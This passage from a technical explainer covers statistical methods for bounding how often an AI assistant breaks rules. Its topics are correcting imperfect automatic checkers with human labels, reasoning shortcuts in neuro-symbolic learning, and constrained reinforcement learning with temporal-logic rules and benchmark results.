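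Estimating s takes a lot of human labeling. If V is 1.3%, people would have to read about 7,900 random transcripts to find 100 violations, and that count would already give an upper bound on V of about 1.5% without any checker. Violations that customers complained about would be easier to find, but they are probably also more obvious, so the checker would catch more of them and the estimate of s would be too high.

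Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test that wastes less of the confidence budget. To test whether V is below a threshold α, they convert α into a threshold for the flagged rate,

(1 − c) + (s + c − 1)α,

and subtract a single margin for the uncertainty in all three estimates. For α = 2%, the converted threshold is 2.58% and the margin is 0.53 points, so the assistant passes if its flagged rate is below 2.05%. At 2%, it just passes, even though the separate limits supported only a V of 2.35%. The single margin is smaller because the three estimates are unlikely to be at their worst simultaneously.

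But the margin relies on a bell-curve approximation. According to the paper's abstract, the method controls the error probability for finite samples, but the theorem allows an extra error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of labels. With 100 violations and ten false alarms, that extra error may not be small compared with 5%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can be poor when failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial limits as a future improvement.

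They also work out when using the checker improves on a test based only on the same human labels. By their formula, with a V of 1.3%, a threshold of 2% and s = 0.80, the checker helps only if its specificity, c, is above about 0.997. With a specificity of 99%, the test would be less likely to approve a compliant assistant than a test using human labels alone.

### Many automatic checks and a few human ones

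Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human labels to correct the flagged rate without estimating s and c. Suppose the checker again flags 2% of 100,000 transcripts, and people read a random 2,000 of them. In that sample, the checker flags 40 transcripts and people find 25 violations, 20 of which the checker flagged. That is 15 more flags than violations, or 0.75% of the sample. Subtracting 0.75 points from 2% gives an estimated V of 1.25%. If people read a random sample from the same population, the estimate is right on average, however bad the checker is.

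Even so, PPI gains nothing here. The checker made 25 mistakes in the sample (20 false alarms and 5 missed violations), as many as there were violations, so the correction is as uncertain as a direct count. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human count and adjusts it only partly towards the checker:

V̂ = V_human + λ(q_all − q_sample).

V_human is the violation rate that people found, q_all is the flagged rate on the large set, and q_sample is the flagged rate on the transcripts that people read. Setting λ = 0 ignores the checker, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value here is 0.49. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for these methods, which imply the following widths for the shop:

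| Method | Width of 95% interval for V |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.97 points |
| PPI | 0.99 points |
| PPI++ | 0.76 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.23 points |

To get the PPI++ width from human labels alone, people would have to read about 3,250 transcripts instead of 2,000. Chen and colleagues prove that, for large samples, PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be when the labels are yes or no.

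They also tested the methods on people's preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, with 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair. They used the human labels for a random 10% of the comparisons (41 to 49 labels) and a language-model judge for the rest. Over 1,000 random splits, the average width of a 90% interval for Claude's win rate was 27 to 30 points with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. For some combinations of judge and chatbot, the interval without any correction never contained the true win rate. However, the usual formula applied to the human labels alone gives a width of about 24 to 26 points, so the judges in this test were apparently too weak to add anything useful.

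Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reached a similar result with Rogan–Gladen. For six chatbots, again with 10% of the comparisons used to measure the judge, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide to show that a violation rate is below 1%. None of the seven judges they examined on this benchmark gave a more precise estimate than human labels alone, although one did on an easier benchmark. Under their condition for large samples, a judge with equal s and c gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone only if both are at least 0.85 when half of all outputs are violations, or at least 0.988 when V is 1.3%.

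Lee and colleagues show that PPI can be biased if the human labels come from a population with a different violation rate, even when s and c are unchanged. Rogan–Gladen avoids this bias. Suppose the shop reuses last month's correction of about 0.74 points, from when V was 1.25%, and V has since risen to 3%. The flagged rate is now 3.4%, so PPI gives 2.6%, while Rogan–Gladen gives 3%. But if the shop has retrained the assistant, s and c have probably changed too, and both methods need new labels.

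Shen and colleagues instead restrict s and c to 75% intervals calculated from the human labels, then find the most likely failure rate within those limits. When they estimated how often a language model gave unsafe responses, the average squared error was around 9% lower than with the best existing methods, and over 30% lower in some tests when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence. This improves the estimate but does not bound V. If the interval for the false-alarm rate is too high, the method attributes too many flags to false alarms and underestimates V. More automatic checks will not remove that bias.

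### When people disagree about the rule

All these corrections treat human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. For Rule B, two careful people may read "I've been waiting three weeks and I'm done with this" and disagree about whether the customer is distressed. A second reading will fix the mistake if one person overlooked a sentence, but if they understand "distressed" differently, there is no settled answer to whether the transcript violates the rule.

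One could treat labellers as classifiers with unknown error rates. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, estimate such rates from how often classifiers agree and how often their answers contradict known logical rules. Agreement alone cannot determine the rates, because flipping every true label and subtracting each error rate from 100% (10% becomes 90%) fits the answers equally well. They therefore assume that most classifiers do better than chance. Their estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy, which is too coarse for a V near 1%. The method also assumes that every transcript has a correct label, which may not be true of borderline ones.

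A bound can still be meaningful if it specifies whose judgement counts. Suppose three people label each of 10,000 transcripts. All three find a violation in 40, exactly two in 50 and exactly one in 120. The shop could report any of these rates:

| What counts as a violation | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| All three labellers find one | 0.40% |
| At least two find one | 0.90% |
| One labeller, chosen at random, finds one | 1.13% |
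| At least one finds one | 2.10% |

Under each definition, a transcript either breaks the rule or doesn't, so the shop can calculate a binomial limit on the violation rate for any definition. The assistant's observed violation rate is below 1% under two definitions and above 1% under the others. The shop therefore has to choose the definition before it sees the labels, or it could pick one that the assistant passes.

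The limit also depends on who does the labelling. If the same three people label everything, the limit applies to violations as those three would judge them. To cover a wider group, such as all of the shop's support staff, the shop has to draw new labellers at random from that group for each transcript. The limit also depends on the size of the panel, because adding labellers can only raise the "at least one" rate and lower the "all" rate.

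## When some terms of the rule have no labels

Correcting for a faulty checker requires outputs that people have labelled, but sometimes people have recorded only outcomes. The shop may know which conversations its staff took over, but not which customers were distressed. A developer can train a network to predict the missing labels by adjusting it until the rule, applied to its predictions, gives the recorded outcomes. The network can match those outcomes while giving the terms the wrong meaning, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

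### Right answers from wrong terms

Suppose each input has two hidden facts, a and b, and its label is 1 if a or b is true but not both. The training data contain the inputs and the labels, but not a or b. This is what happens if a model inverts both facts:

| True a | True b | Label | Model's a | Model's b | Label from the model's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
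| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model predicts every label correctly but gets every term wrong. The error can't be found by collecting more data of the same kind, because these four cases are the only ones.

Changing how training weighs the rule won't help either. The violation term is zero for both the correct model and the inverted one, so scaling it with a multiplier favors neither. A proximal update keeps the model close to whichever solution it is already approaching. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) lists networks trained with semantic loss among those that can take reasoning shortcuts, because a network can be accurate and consistent with the rule while getting the terms wrong.

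Shortcuts also occur in the digit-sum task. In one version that Takemura and Inoue tested, the training pairs came from only four equations: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that reads every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3 gets all four sums right. A network that reads 2, 3 and 4 as 4, 1 and 2 also gets them right.

The damage often appears only when a second rule uses the same terms. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its network classifies both as red lights, the car still stops whenever it should. A new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. Because the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car may drive at them.

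### What a violation bound then covers

Suppose the shop's staff take over a conversation when a customer is distressed or reports fraud. A network trained on the takeover records could output "fraud" in both cases and still predict every takeover correctly. Its "distressed" output would then always be "no", so if the shop used that output to check Rule B, it would measure a violation rate of zero. As with the distress classifier, that rate and any bound on it depend on which customers the network labels "distressed", not on which customers are distressed.

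To say something about the real rule, the shop needs to know how often the terms are wrong. Let Vₘ be the violation rate according to the model's terms, and let eᵢ be the probability that the model gets term i wrong. Take any output that breaks the real rule. If the rule also comes out broken under the model's terms, Vₘ includes that output. If it comes out kept, the model must have at least one term wrong. Therefore

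V ≤ Vₘ + P(at least one term is wrong) ≤ Vₘ + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ.

The error rates can easily make up most of this bound. Suppose a rule has three terms, and people check each one on 100 random examples without finding an error. For all three error limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each can have a third of the 5% chance of failure, which gives an exact binomial limit of 4.0% per term. With a measured Vₘ of 0.5%, the upper bound on V is then about 12.5%, even if the 0.5% is exact.

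If people check all three terms on the same 100 examples, the chance that any term is wrong is at most 3.0%, which lowers the bound to 3.5%. Those labels also show directly whether each of the 100 outputs broke the rule. If none did, the labels give a bound of 3.0% on V without the model's terms.

The inequality is more useful when the shop can reuse the labels. It can reuse labels for whether a customer's first message shows distress, because they do not depend on the assistant's reply. If the shop checks the distress classifier on 3,000 random messages and finds no errors, the classifier's error rate is at most 0.1%. That limit still applies after the shop retrains the assistant, as long as the classifier and the kind of messages stay the same. It holds even if the assistant has learned to exploit every classifier mistake, because the inequality already assumes that every mistake hides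 a violation. A checker's sensitivity, however, can fall sharply when the assistant trains against it.

Only some of the classifier's errors can hide a violation. In the earlier example, the classifier missed distressed customers who made up 1% of all customers. If it also wrongly flags another 3% as distressed, its total error rate is 4%. False alarms cannot hide a violation of Rule B, so the shop only needs to add 1 percentage point to Vₘ rather than 4.

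### When outcomes determine the terms

Sometimes the outcomes contain enough information to rule out shortcuts. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He and Li, 2025) shows when this happens for networks that already sort inputs into the right groups. For digits, this means the network gives all images of the same digit the same name, and no two digits share a name. It only has to learn the correct name for each group.

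He and Li turn this into a puzzle in which the unknowns are the groups' names and each training example is a constraint. They prove that the task is learnable exactly when the puzzle has one solution. Ordinary digit addition has one solution if all pairs of digits can occur, but the "a or b but not both" task has two, so it is unlearnable.

When there is one solution, the number of examples needed is

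N > (1/κ) log(|B|/ε),

where |B| is the number of combinations of terms that can occur and κ is the smallest probability of any of them. With this many examples, every combination appears at least once, except with probability ε. For 100 equally likely pairs of digits and ε = 5%, that takes about 760 examples. If the rarest pair has a probability of 1 in 100,000, it takes 760,000.

When there are several solutions, the theory limits the average error to d/L, where L is the number of groups and d is the number of groups that the solutions name differently. For example, if the label is the remainder when the sum is divided by 9, then 0 and 9 are interchangeable and d/L is 2/10. But the proof assumes that all groups are equally common. If half of the images were zeros or nines, swapping the two would make half of the readings wrong.

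The assumption about groups matters too. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, point out that a network could get sums right without learning to read digits, for example by reading every pair that adds up to 10 as 8 and 2. A proof by He and Li shows that a sufficiently flexible network always has such a wrong solution if some label fits more than one combination. They suggest pre-training to make inputs with the same meaning cluster together, but an unlabelled term such as distress may not form a neat cluster.

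*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) replaces the assumption about groups with the assumption that the inputs are independent draws from the same population. A single network reads several inputs, one at a time. The paper requires that repeating one hidden label give a different outcome from repeating any other. Sums meet this condition, because 3 + 3 differs from 4 + 4. The "a or b but not both" rule does not, because two zeros and two ones both give 0.

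For pairs of digits, we can calculate how well the sums limit reading errors. Let e be the probability that the network misreads a digit, and R the probability that it gets a sum wrong.

- There are 90 ways to mistake one digit for another. If the network makes the same mistake on both images, the sum is wrong. This gives e² ≤ 90R.
- If it misreads exactly one image, the sum is also wrong. This gives 2e(1 − e) ≤ R.

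With R = 1%, the second inequality requires e to be either at most about 0.5% or at least about 99.5%. The first requires e to be at most 95%, which rules out the higher range. The network therefore misreads at most about 0.5% of digits, even though none of them are labelled.

The first inequality alone would be nearly useless here. Wang and colleagues' general result is similarly weak, because for M inputs the limit on e shrinks only like the M-th root of R. The faster rate requires that changing one particular input always changes the rule's outcome. This is true of sums but not of products, where a zero hides errors in the other digits. The four-equation task doesn't meet the conditions either, because its pairs are not drawn independently.

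Two conditions are hard for the shop to meet. Distress and fraud are different facts about one conversation rather than two draws of the same kind, and it is hard to tell from a takeover record which was present. In *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) study the gap between a network's error on its terms and its error on the training objective, which they call shortcut risk. They found this risk falls as the rules become more complex. It also depends on the method. Abductive learning replaces the network's terms with nearby ones that fit the rules and trains on those, so the choice of what counts as "nearby" can reduce or increase the number of shortcuts.

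### The cost of finding and repairing shortcuts

A developer can search for shortcuts before training by listing every assignment of names that satisfies the rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) does this with a logic solver. In its simplest example, a network has to match four groups of images to the digits 0 to 3. In the training data, the digits for the first and fourth groups add up to 3, and so do those for the second and third. Eight one-to-one assignments fit these sums, and seven of them are shortcuts.

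Checking a proposed shortcut is easy, but proving that none exist can require a search that grows exponentially with the number of terms. Takemura and colleagues show that deciding whether a rule set has no shortcuts is coNP-complete and that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard when each repair can fix several names at once. No known algorithm solves every case of these problems quickly, but a solver can handle many small rule sets.

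Terms can have a shortcut even if exchanging any two names breaks a rule, so testing every pair doesn't show that the terms are safe. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three groups, where each group's digit must be one more than the previous group's, with 0 following 2. Every exchange breaks a rule, but the groups can still be (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 1).

Labels can settle which assignment is right. If there are k shortcuts and r possible names, a developer needs at least log(k + 1)/log(r) labels, rounded up, and never more than the number of groups in dispute. The four-group example needs at least two, and two are enough. Learning that the first group is 0 leaves two assignments, and a label for the second group decides between them. (The paper also claims that fixing the second group as 1 leaves four of the eight assignments. It leaves two, and four is the correct figure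 only if different groups may share a name.)

The repair algorithm finds a shortcut, fixes one name on which the shortcut differs from the intended assignment, and repeats until no shortcuts are left. This takes at most k rounds, but may use more labels than necessary.

These label counts serve a different purpose from the 100 labels per term in the transfer inequality. Two labels can identify what the groups mean if the network sorts every image into the right group, but they provide almost no evidence that it does.

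### How much the remedies help

Limits on the network's architecture can reduce the number of labels required. In the "a or b but not both" task, a single network that takes both facts as input can give any answer for each of the four combinations. Each label fits two answers, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to get all the labels right, including the intended one. If separate networks read a and b from separate inputs, only two of these remain, the correct reading and the inverted one. One labelled example of a is then enough to rule out the inverted reading, whereas the joint network would need a labelled example for each combination. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) counts shortcuts in a similar way under idealized conditions and compares separating the networks with labelling terms, training on several tasks, and requiring the terms to contain enough information to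 reconstruct the input.

Galván-López and colleagues tested training with one labelled example of each term. Their network compares new images with the labelled example and slightly altered copies of it. Among the combinations that fit the rule, training gives more weight to those that match these examples. When the network had to read digits from sums, its accuracy on individual digits was 96%, compared with 27% for an earlier method without labelled examples. On small Sudoku boards marked only as valid or invalid, its accuracy was 99%, compared with 32%. Another earlier method that combined semantic loss with one labelled example per term did about as well, which suggests that the examples explain most of the gain. But a 4% error rate per digit adds 8 percentage points to a bound for a rule with two digits.

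Adding constraints helped some systems in Takemura and Inoue's four-equation task and not others. The equation 0 + 2 = 2 is enough to rule out the alternative readings, because it forces 2 to mean 2, and the other sums then settle 3 and 4. They also tried adding 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4. The table shows accuracy on individual digits:

| System | Four equations | With 0 + 2 = 2 | All seven equations |
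|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, rules list the digit pairs | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| NeurASP, rules use arithmetic | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

An accuracy of 41% is about what a network would get by reading only zeros and ones correctly. The fifth equation leaves only one possible assignment of names, yet most of the systems still failed to learn it. Training may therefore miss a solution even when it is unique. The way a developer writes the same rule can also matter, as the two versions of NeurASP show.

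Several tasks that share terms can rule out each other's shortcuts. He and Li trained a network on pairs of digits, each labelled with the remainders of the sum after division by two different numbers. With only one divisor, whether 2, 3 or 4, all ten digits are ambiguous. With 2 and 3, eight are still ambiguous, because digits such as 0 and 6 have the same remainders. With 3 and 4, only the correct reading fits the labels, and in their experiment the network learned to recognise the digits. The shop could apply this idea by adding records that involve distress but not fraud, such as complaints about the tone of a reply.

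A network's output can also represent uncertainty about which reading is right. In the "a or b but not both" task with a label of 1, such an output would give a 50% chance to "a is true and b is false" and a 50% chance to the reverse. Both possibilities fit the label, so the output satisfies the rule with certainty. A network that treats its terms as independent cannot represent this distribution. If it gives each term a 50% chance of being true, the rule holds only half the time, so training pushes it towards confidence in one reading. Takemura and colleagues cite a 2025 result by van Krieken and colleagues that the independence assumption prevents networks from representing this kind of uncertainty correctly.

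Some methods instead combine several networks that have settled on different readings. Marconato and colleagues distinguish being aware of shortcuts from preventing them, but note that awareness can help with prevention because the networks' disagreements show where labels would be most useful. The shop could also have the assistant offer a human agent whenever the networks disagree about distress. Violations would then go undetected only where the networks agree and are wrong, and the shop would still need labels to bound how often that happens.

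### Temporal rules that no data can ground

Some rules about sequences of events leave terms ambiguous even with unlimited data. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) studies a simulated agent that has to visit a pickaxe, a door and a lava cell in any order. The agent receives images and rewards, and it knows the rule, but nobody tells it what the objects look like. The three names are interchangeable in this rule, which allows six arrangements. The other two terms, "gem" and "empty cell", don't affect the reward, so each can be read as either one, which allows four combinations for each arrangement. Altogether, 24 readings give the right reward for every possible sequence, and 23 of them are wrong.

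Umili and colleagues call such shortcuts unremovable because they depend only on the rule. Their algorithm finds these shortcuts by starting with every possible renaming of the terms and testing each one on longer and longer sequences. It discards a renaming as soon as the reward changes, and it stops extending a sequence once further steps cannot affect the result. For tasks that required visits in any order or in a fixed order, an average of 27.3 of the 3,125 possible renamings remained, including the correct one. When the tasks also included things to avoid, the average was 6. The algorithm took less than a second on average, compared with about seven minutes for checking every renaming in full.

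The agents learned the tasks well despite this ambiguity, and their rewards were often close to those of agents that knew the terms from the start. This is expected because swapping "door" and "lava" makes no difference when the agent has to visit both. But if someone later reuses the swapped terms in the rule "never enter lava", the agent will avoid doors and walk into lava.

### Which parts keep a usable bound

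Missing labels for one term do not affect rules that don't use it. The shop can still test Rule A on fresh data and report a bound for it, whatever the network's "distressed" output represents. It should report the two rules separately, because a bound on the chance of breaking at least one of them requires a bound for each.

A rule can also keep its bound if every reading that fits the outcomes gives the same result. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the assistant must alert a manager when a customer is distressed or reports fraud. The network that calls both cases "fraud" still gets the combined condition right. If staff took over exactly when they should have, the shop can use its takeover records to check the combined condition, though not either part alone. If the network gets the condition wrong in at most 0.2% of conversations, V is at most Vₘ + 0.2%.

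For other rules, the shop can give the unlabelled term whatever value makes the rule hardest to keep. For Rule B, that means treating every customer as distressed. If the assistant fails to offer a human agent in 0.8% of all conversations, V is at most 0.8%, whatever "distressed" means. This limit is useful only if the assistant makes the offer to nearly everyone. If it makes the offer to one customer in ten, the limit is 90%.

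The same method is more useful when a grounded term narrows the rule. Suppose staff must call distressed customers before the assistant refunds them more than $500. Refunds this large make up 2% of requests, and three-quarters of them have a recorded call. Only the remaining 0.5% of requests can break the rule, so V is at most 0.5% even without labels for distress. The conditional rate could still be as high as 100%.

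## Rules about sequences of actions

An assistant handling a refund may take dozens of actions, such as looking up the order, asking a colleague for approval, waiting, and writing to the customer. Its output is then a run, the whole sequence of situations and actions, and V is the probability that a run breaks the rule at least once. Training methods for agents usually limit the expected cost of a run instead. Whether and how this limits V depends on how the developer counts the cost.

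### Two rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". Gφ means that φ holds at every step, Fφ that it holds at some step, and φ U ψ that φ holds at every step until ψ does. For a run about one refund above $500, "never pay before approval" is

(¬pay U approval) ∨ G ¬pay.

The second half is there because "until" on its own requires approval to come eventually, and an assistant that never pays should also count as keeping the rule. "Every request is eventually answered" is

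G( request → F answer ).

An automaton, a small machine with a fixed list of states, can check the payment rule during the run. It starts in the state "waiting". An approval moves it to "approved", where it stays. A payment while it is "waiting" moves it to "broken" and adds a cost of 1, but a payment after approval adds no cost. The cost therefore depends on the past, and the automaton's state records all the relevant history. If the developer adds that state to the agent's description of its situation, the cost depends only on the current situation and action.

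The answer rule is harder to check because no finite log can break it: the answer might still come. An automaton for this rule accepts an infinite run if it keeps returning to certain states forever, so there is no definite moment at which to charge a cost. Developers can charge for every step on which a request is still open, but that also penalises slow answers, which the formula allows. A deadline such as "within 100 steps" gives the breach a definite time, at the price of changing the rule. (Both rules also need grounded terms, since some temporal rules leave their terms ambiguous whatever the data.)

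### Small rates over long runs

Suppose an assistant has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, independently. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%, the same as for the attacker with 1,000 attempts. Reducing V to 1% requires a rate of about 0.001% per step.

If the steps aren't independent, the rate per step constrains V even less. With the same rate of 0.1% per step, V could be as low as 0.1% if the assistant breaks the rule at every step of one run in a thousand, or as high as 100% if it breaks the rule exactly once in every run. A test on fresh data should therefore count whole runs. If the runs are independent, the binomial limit holds however strongly the steps within a run depend on each other.

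### From expected cost to V

The standard model for training agents under a limit is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward r and a cost c for every step, and a limit d. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The problem is to

maximise E[ Σ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ d.

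This is an average constraint over runs. If every breach costs 1, the total cost is the number of breaches, N. Every run with a breach has an N of at least 1, so Markov's inequality gives

V = P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ d.

With d = 0.01, V is at most 1%, and the argument doesn't need the steps to be independent.

The automaton for the payment rule counts only the first breach, so N is either 0 or 1 and E[N] equals V. Reinforcement learning can train on this count even though it has no slope, because training adjusts the probabilities of actions without differentiating the count. A multiplier can then act directly on V, which avoids the mismatch between a smooth violation term and the rule.

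Benchmarks usually set much looser limits. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) train simulated drivers with a limit of 25 on the expected cost per episode. This limit gives no useful bound on the chance of incurring any cost, and a policy that meets it can still have a cost of 100 or more in a quarter of its episodes.

### What discounting hides

Many methods multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. A breach at any step up to T then contributes at least γᵀ, so the chance of a breach by step T is at most d/γᵀ. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the limit for the first 200 steps is

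0.01 / 0.99^200 = 7.5%.

This bound is the best possible. An assistant that keeps the rule until step 200 and then breaks it in 7.5% of runs has an expected discounted cost of exactly 0.01. Later breaches add less to the discounted cost. An assistant that breaks the rule at step 500 of every run has a V of 100%, but its discounted cost is 0.0066, which is within the limit.

For a V of 1% over 200 steps, the limit on discounted cost has to be 0.0013. It is simpler to fix the length of a run and leave the cost undiscounted, even if the rewards are discounted.

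### When multipliers close the gap

With three candidate assistants, no choice of multipliers could reach the best compliant one, which left a duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that discounted decision processes have no such gap if the rewards and costs are bounded, some policy meets every limit by a margin, and training can choose any policy.

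The proof describes a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. A single policy can match any mixture of two policies' frequencies by randomising its actions. The best reward therefore changes smoothly as the limit is relaxed, without the sudden drop in loss that created the gap between the three assistants.

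*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* notes the apparent consequence that constrained problems are harder than ordinary ones only because the multipliers must be found.

The hedge "it seems" in that 2021 paper is justified, because a zero gap describes the best achievable values, not the policy that training returns. At the best multiplier, a policy that breaks the limit can still score the same as one that keeps it, as assistants A and B did.

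The theorem also weakens for neural policies. Suppose the network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state to within a total difference of ε. The loss in the optimal value is then at most

(B₀ + ΛB) ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ and B are the largest reward and cost per step, and Λ is the total of the multipliers for a stricter problem, whose limits are tightened by Bε/(1 − γ). For a strict rule, this tightening can be impossible. With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it amounts to one whole breach, and nobody can lower a limit of 0.01 breaches by 1. Λ is then infinite and the bound is empty, as Paternain and colleagues acknowledge for infeasible problems. For that limit, ε would have to be below 0.0001.

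Paternain and colleagues add that most networks in the literature output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, so they cannot match every policy. This matters most for continuous actions such as steering, because a network that chooses from a short list of actions can give each one its own probability.

The gap can reappear when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which one probability is known only to lie within a range. The gap is zero if the range is a single value and positive otherwise.

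### PPO with a Lagrangian

The usual way to train a neural policy under such a limit combines a multiplier with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In Tetteh and Fleming's version, each round of training has these steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Raise or lower the multiplier λ as in dual ascent, according to how far the mean cost per episode is above or below d. (They use an adaptive optimiser for this step.)
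3. Estimate two advantages for each action taken: how much more reward, and how much more cost, it led to than the policy's average in that state.
4. Combine them into A = A_reward − λA_cost.
5. Make actions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, using PPO's limit on the size of the change.

Suppose skipping approval has a reward advantage of 0.3 and a cost advantage of 0.5. At λ = 0.4, A is 0.1 and training makes skipping more common. At λ = 1, A is −0.2 and training makes it less common.

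To limit the change, PPO uses the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probabilities, and maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − κ, 1 + κ)A ),

where "clip" keeps ρ within the given range. With κ = 0.2, training gains nothing from making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely in one round. As noted earlier, this limit helps keep training stable but doesn't bound V.

The multiplier reacts only after costs have occurred, and it can overshoot. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used code library OmniSafe, warns that a large starting value or step size can lead to low reward, and that the policy may otherwise violate the constraint. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) damps the oscillations by also accounting for how the violation is changing. But *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement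 Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that both the plain and damped versions still oscillate and often violate the constraint. Its controller reduced violations by up to 74% in experiments, but this does not establish a bound on violations.

### Violations seed by seed

Tetteh and Fleming tested several methods on a simulated racing track with barriers, training each method with three random seeds to produce three different policies. The table gives results for 50 test episodes per policy, with seeds in the same order throughout. An episode counts as a violation if its cost is above 25. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) is an alternative that builds the constraint into each policy update.

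| Method | Mean cost | Episodes in violation | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 346, 357, 322 | 74%, 82%, 66% | 5.3, 6.9, 4.9 |
| CPO | 41.4, 50.6, 24.7 | 18%, 12%, 12% | 3.0, 2.3, 1.4 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 68, 83, 106 | 22%, 18%, 28% | 5.2, 2.1, 3.1 |

Both constrained methods greatly reduced violations, but only one of their six policies met the limit on average, and it still exceeded the limit in 12% of episodes. That policy also travelled the shortest distance. No policy completed any of the route's seven stages, so part of the apparent safety comes from driving less, just as the assistant can keep Rule A by never paying a large refund.

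Training settings also affected the mean cost of PPO with a Lagrangian. With 40 passes of policy updates per round instead of 10, and a slightly positive starting multiplier, the mean cost was 10.7, compared with 108.6 for the original settings on the same test episodes. The two versions used different seeds, and the new settings used only two, so the settings may not explain the whole difference. Both new policies met the limit on average, but 14% of their episodes exceeded it.

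On a separate driving benchmark, MetaDrive, PPO with a Lagrangian exceeded the limit in 18.0% of episodes in the easiest setting, 32.8% in the middle one and 39.2% in the hardest. In the hardest setting, 31.6% of episodes had a cost above 100. The mean cost must then have been above 31.6, so the policies together also exceeded the limit on average cost. The test scenarios came from the training pool, so new road layouts can't explain this.

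Ranking methods by mean cost can also give a different order from ranking them by their worst episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs during training on a task where a simulated car has to reach a goal. Training with a damped multiplier gave a lower mean cost than training with a plain one (13.7 against 16.7), but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64). The paper's own method adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's state, much as the automaton adds the history of approvals. Its mean cost was 0.2, and its 99th percentile was zero.

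An adaptive multiplier doesn't necessarily produce fewer violations than a well-chosen fixed weight. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two in the same trained model, with the fixed weight selected on training tasks. Both had violation rates between 14% and 19%, and neither had the lower rate in every reported environment.

### PPO-LTL

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PPO-LTL, a method that translates each rule, written in temporal logic, into an automaton that runs alongside the agent and adds a penalty when the agent breaks the rule. If the rule is about reaching a goal, the automaton keeps adding penalties until the agent reaches it. Each rule has a weight for its importance, and multipliers adjust how much the penalties count in the PPO update. The monitoring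 added about 4% to training time in one environment and 1% in the other.

In ZonesEnv, a robot has to visit coloured zones in a permitted order. Its rate of hitting walls was 4.3% and 4.7% under two versions of PPO-LTL, 6.0% under PPO with a Lagrangian, and 3.7% under PPO with no constraint. These figures don't measure how often the robot broke the rules about order, which were the reason for using temporal logic.

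In CARLA, a driving simulator, the results were as follows, with the spread across three seeds:

| Method | Collision rate | Number of collisions | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 26.2% ± 11.5 | 8 | 1.3% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 23.3% ± 8.9 | 103 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.02 | 14.3% ± 11.0 | 154 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.1 | 17.0% ± 14.8 | 10 | 23.6% |

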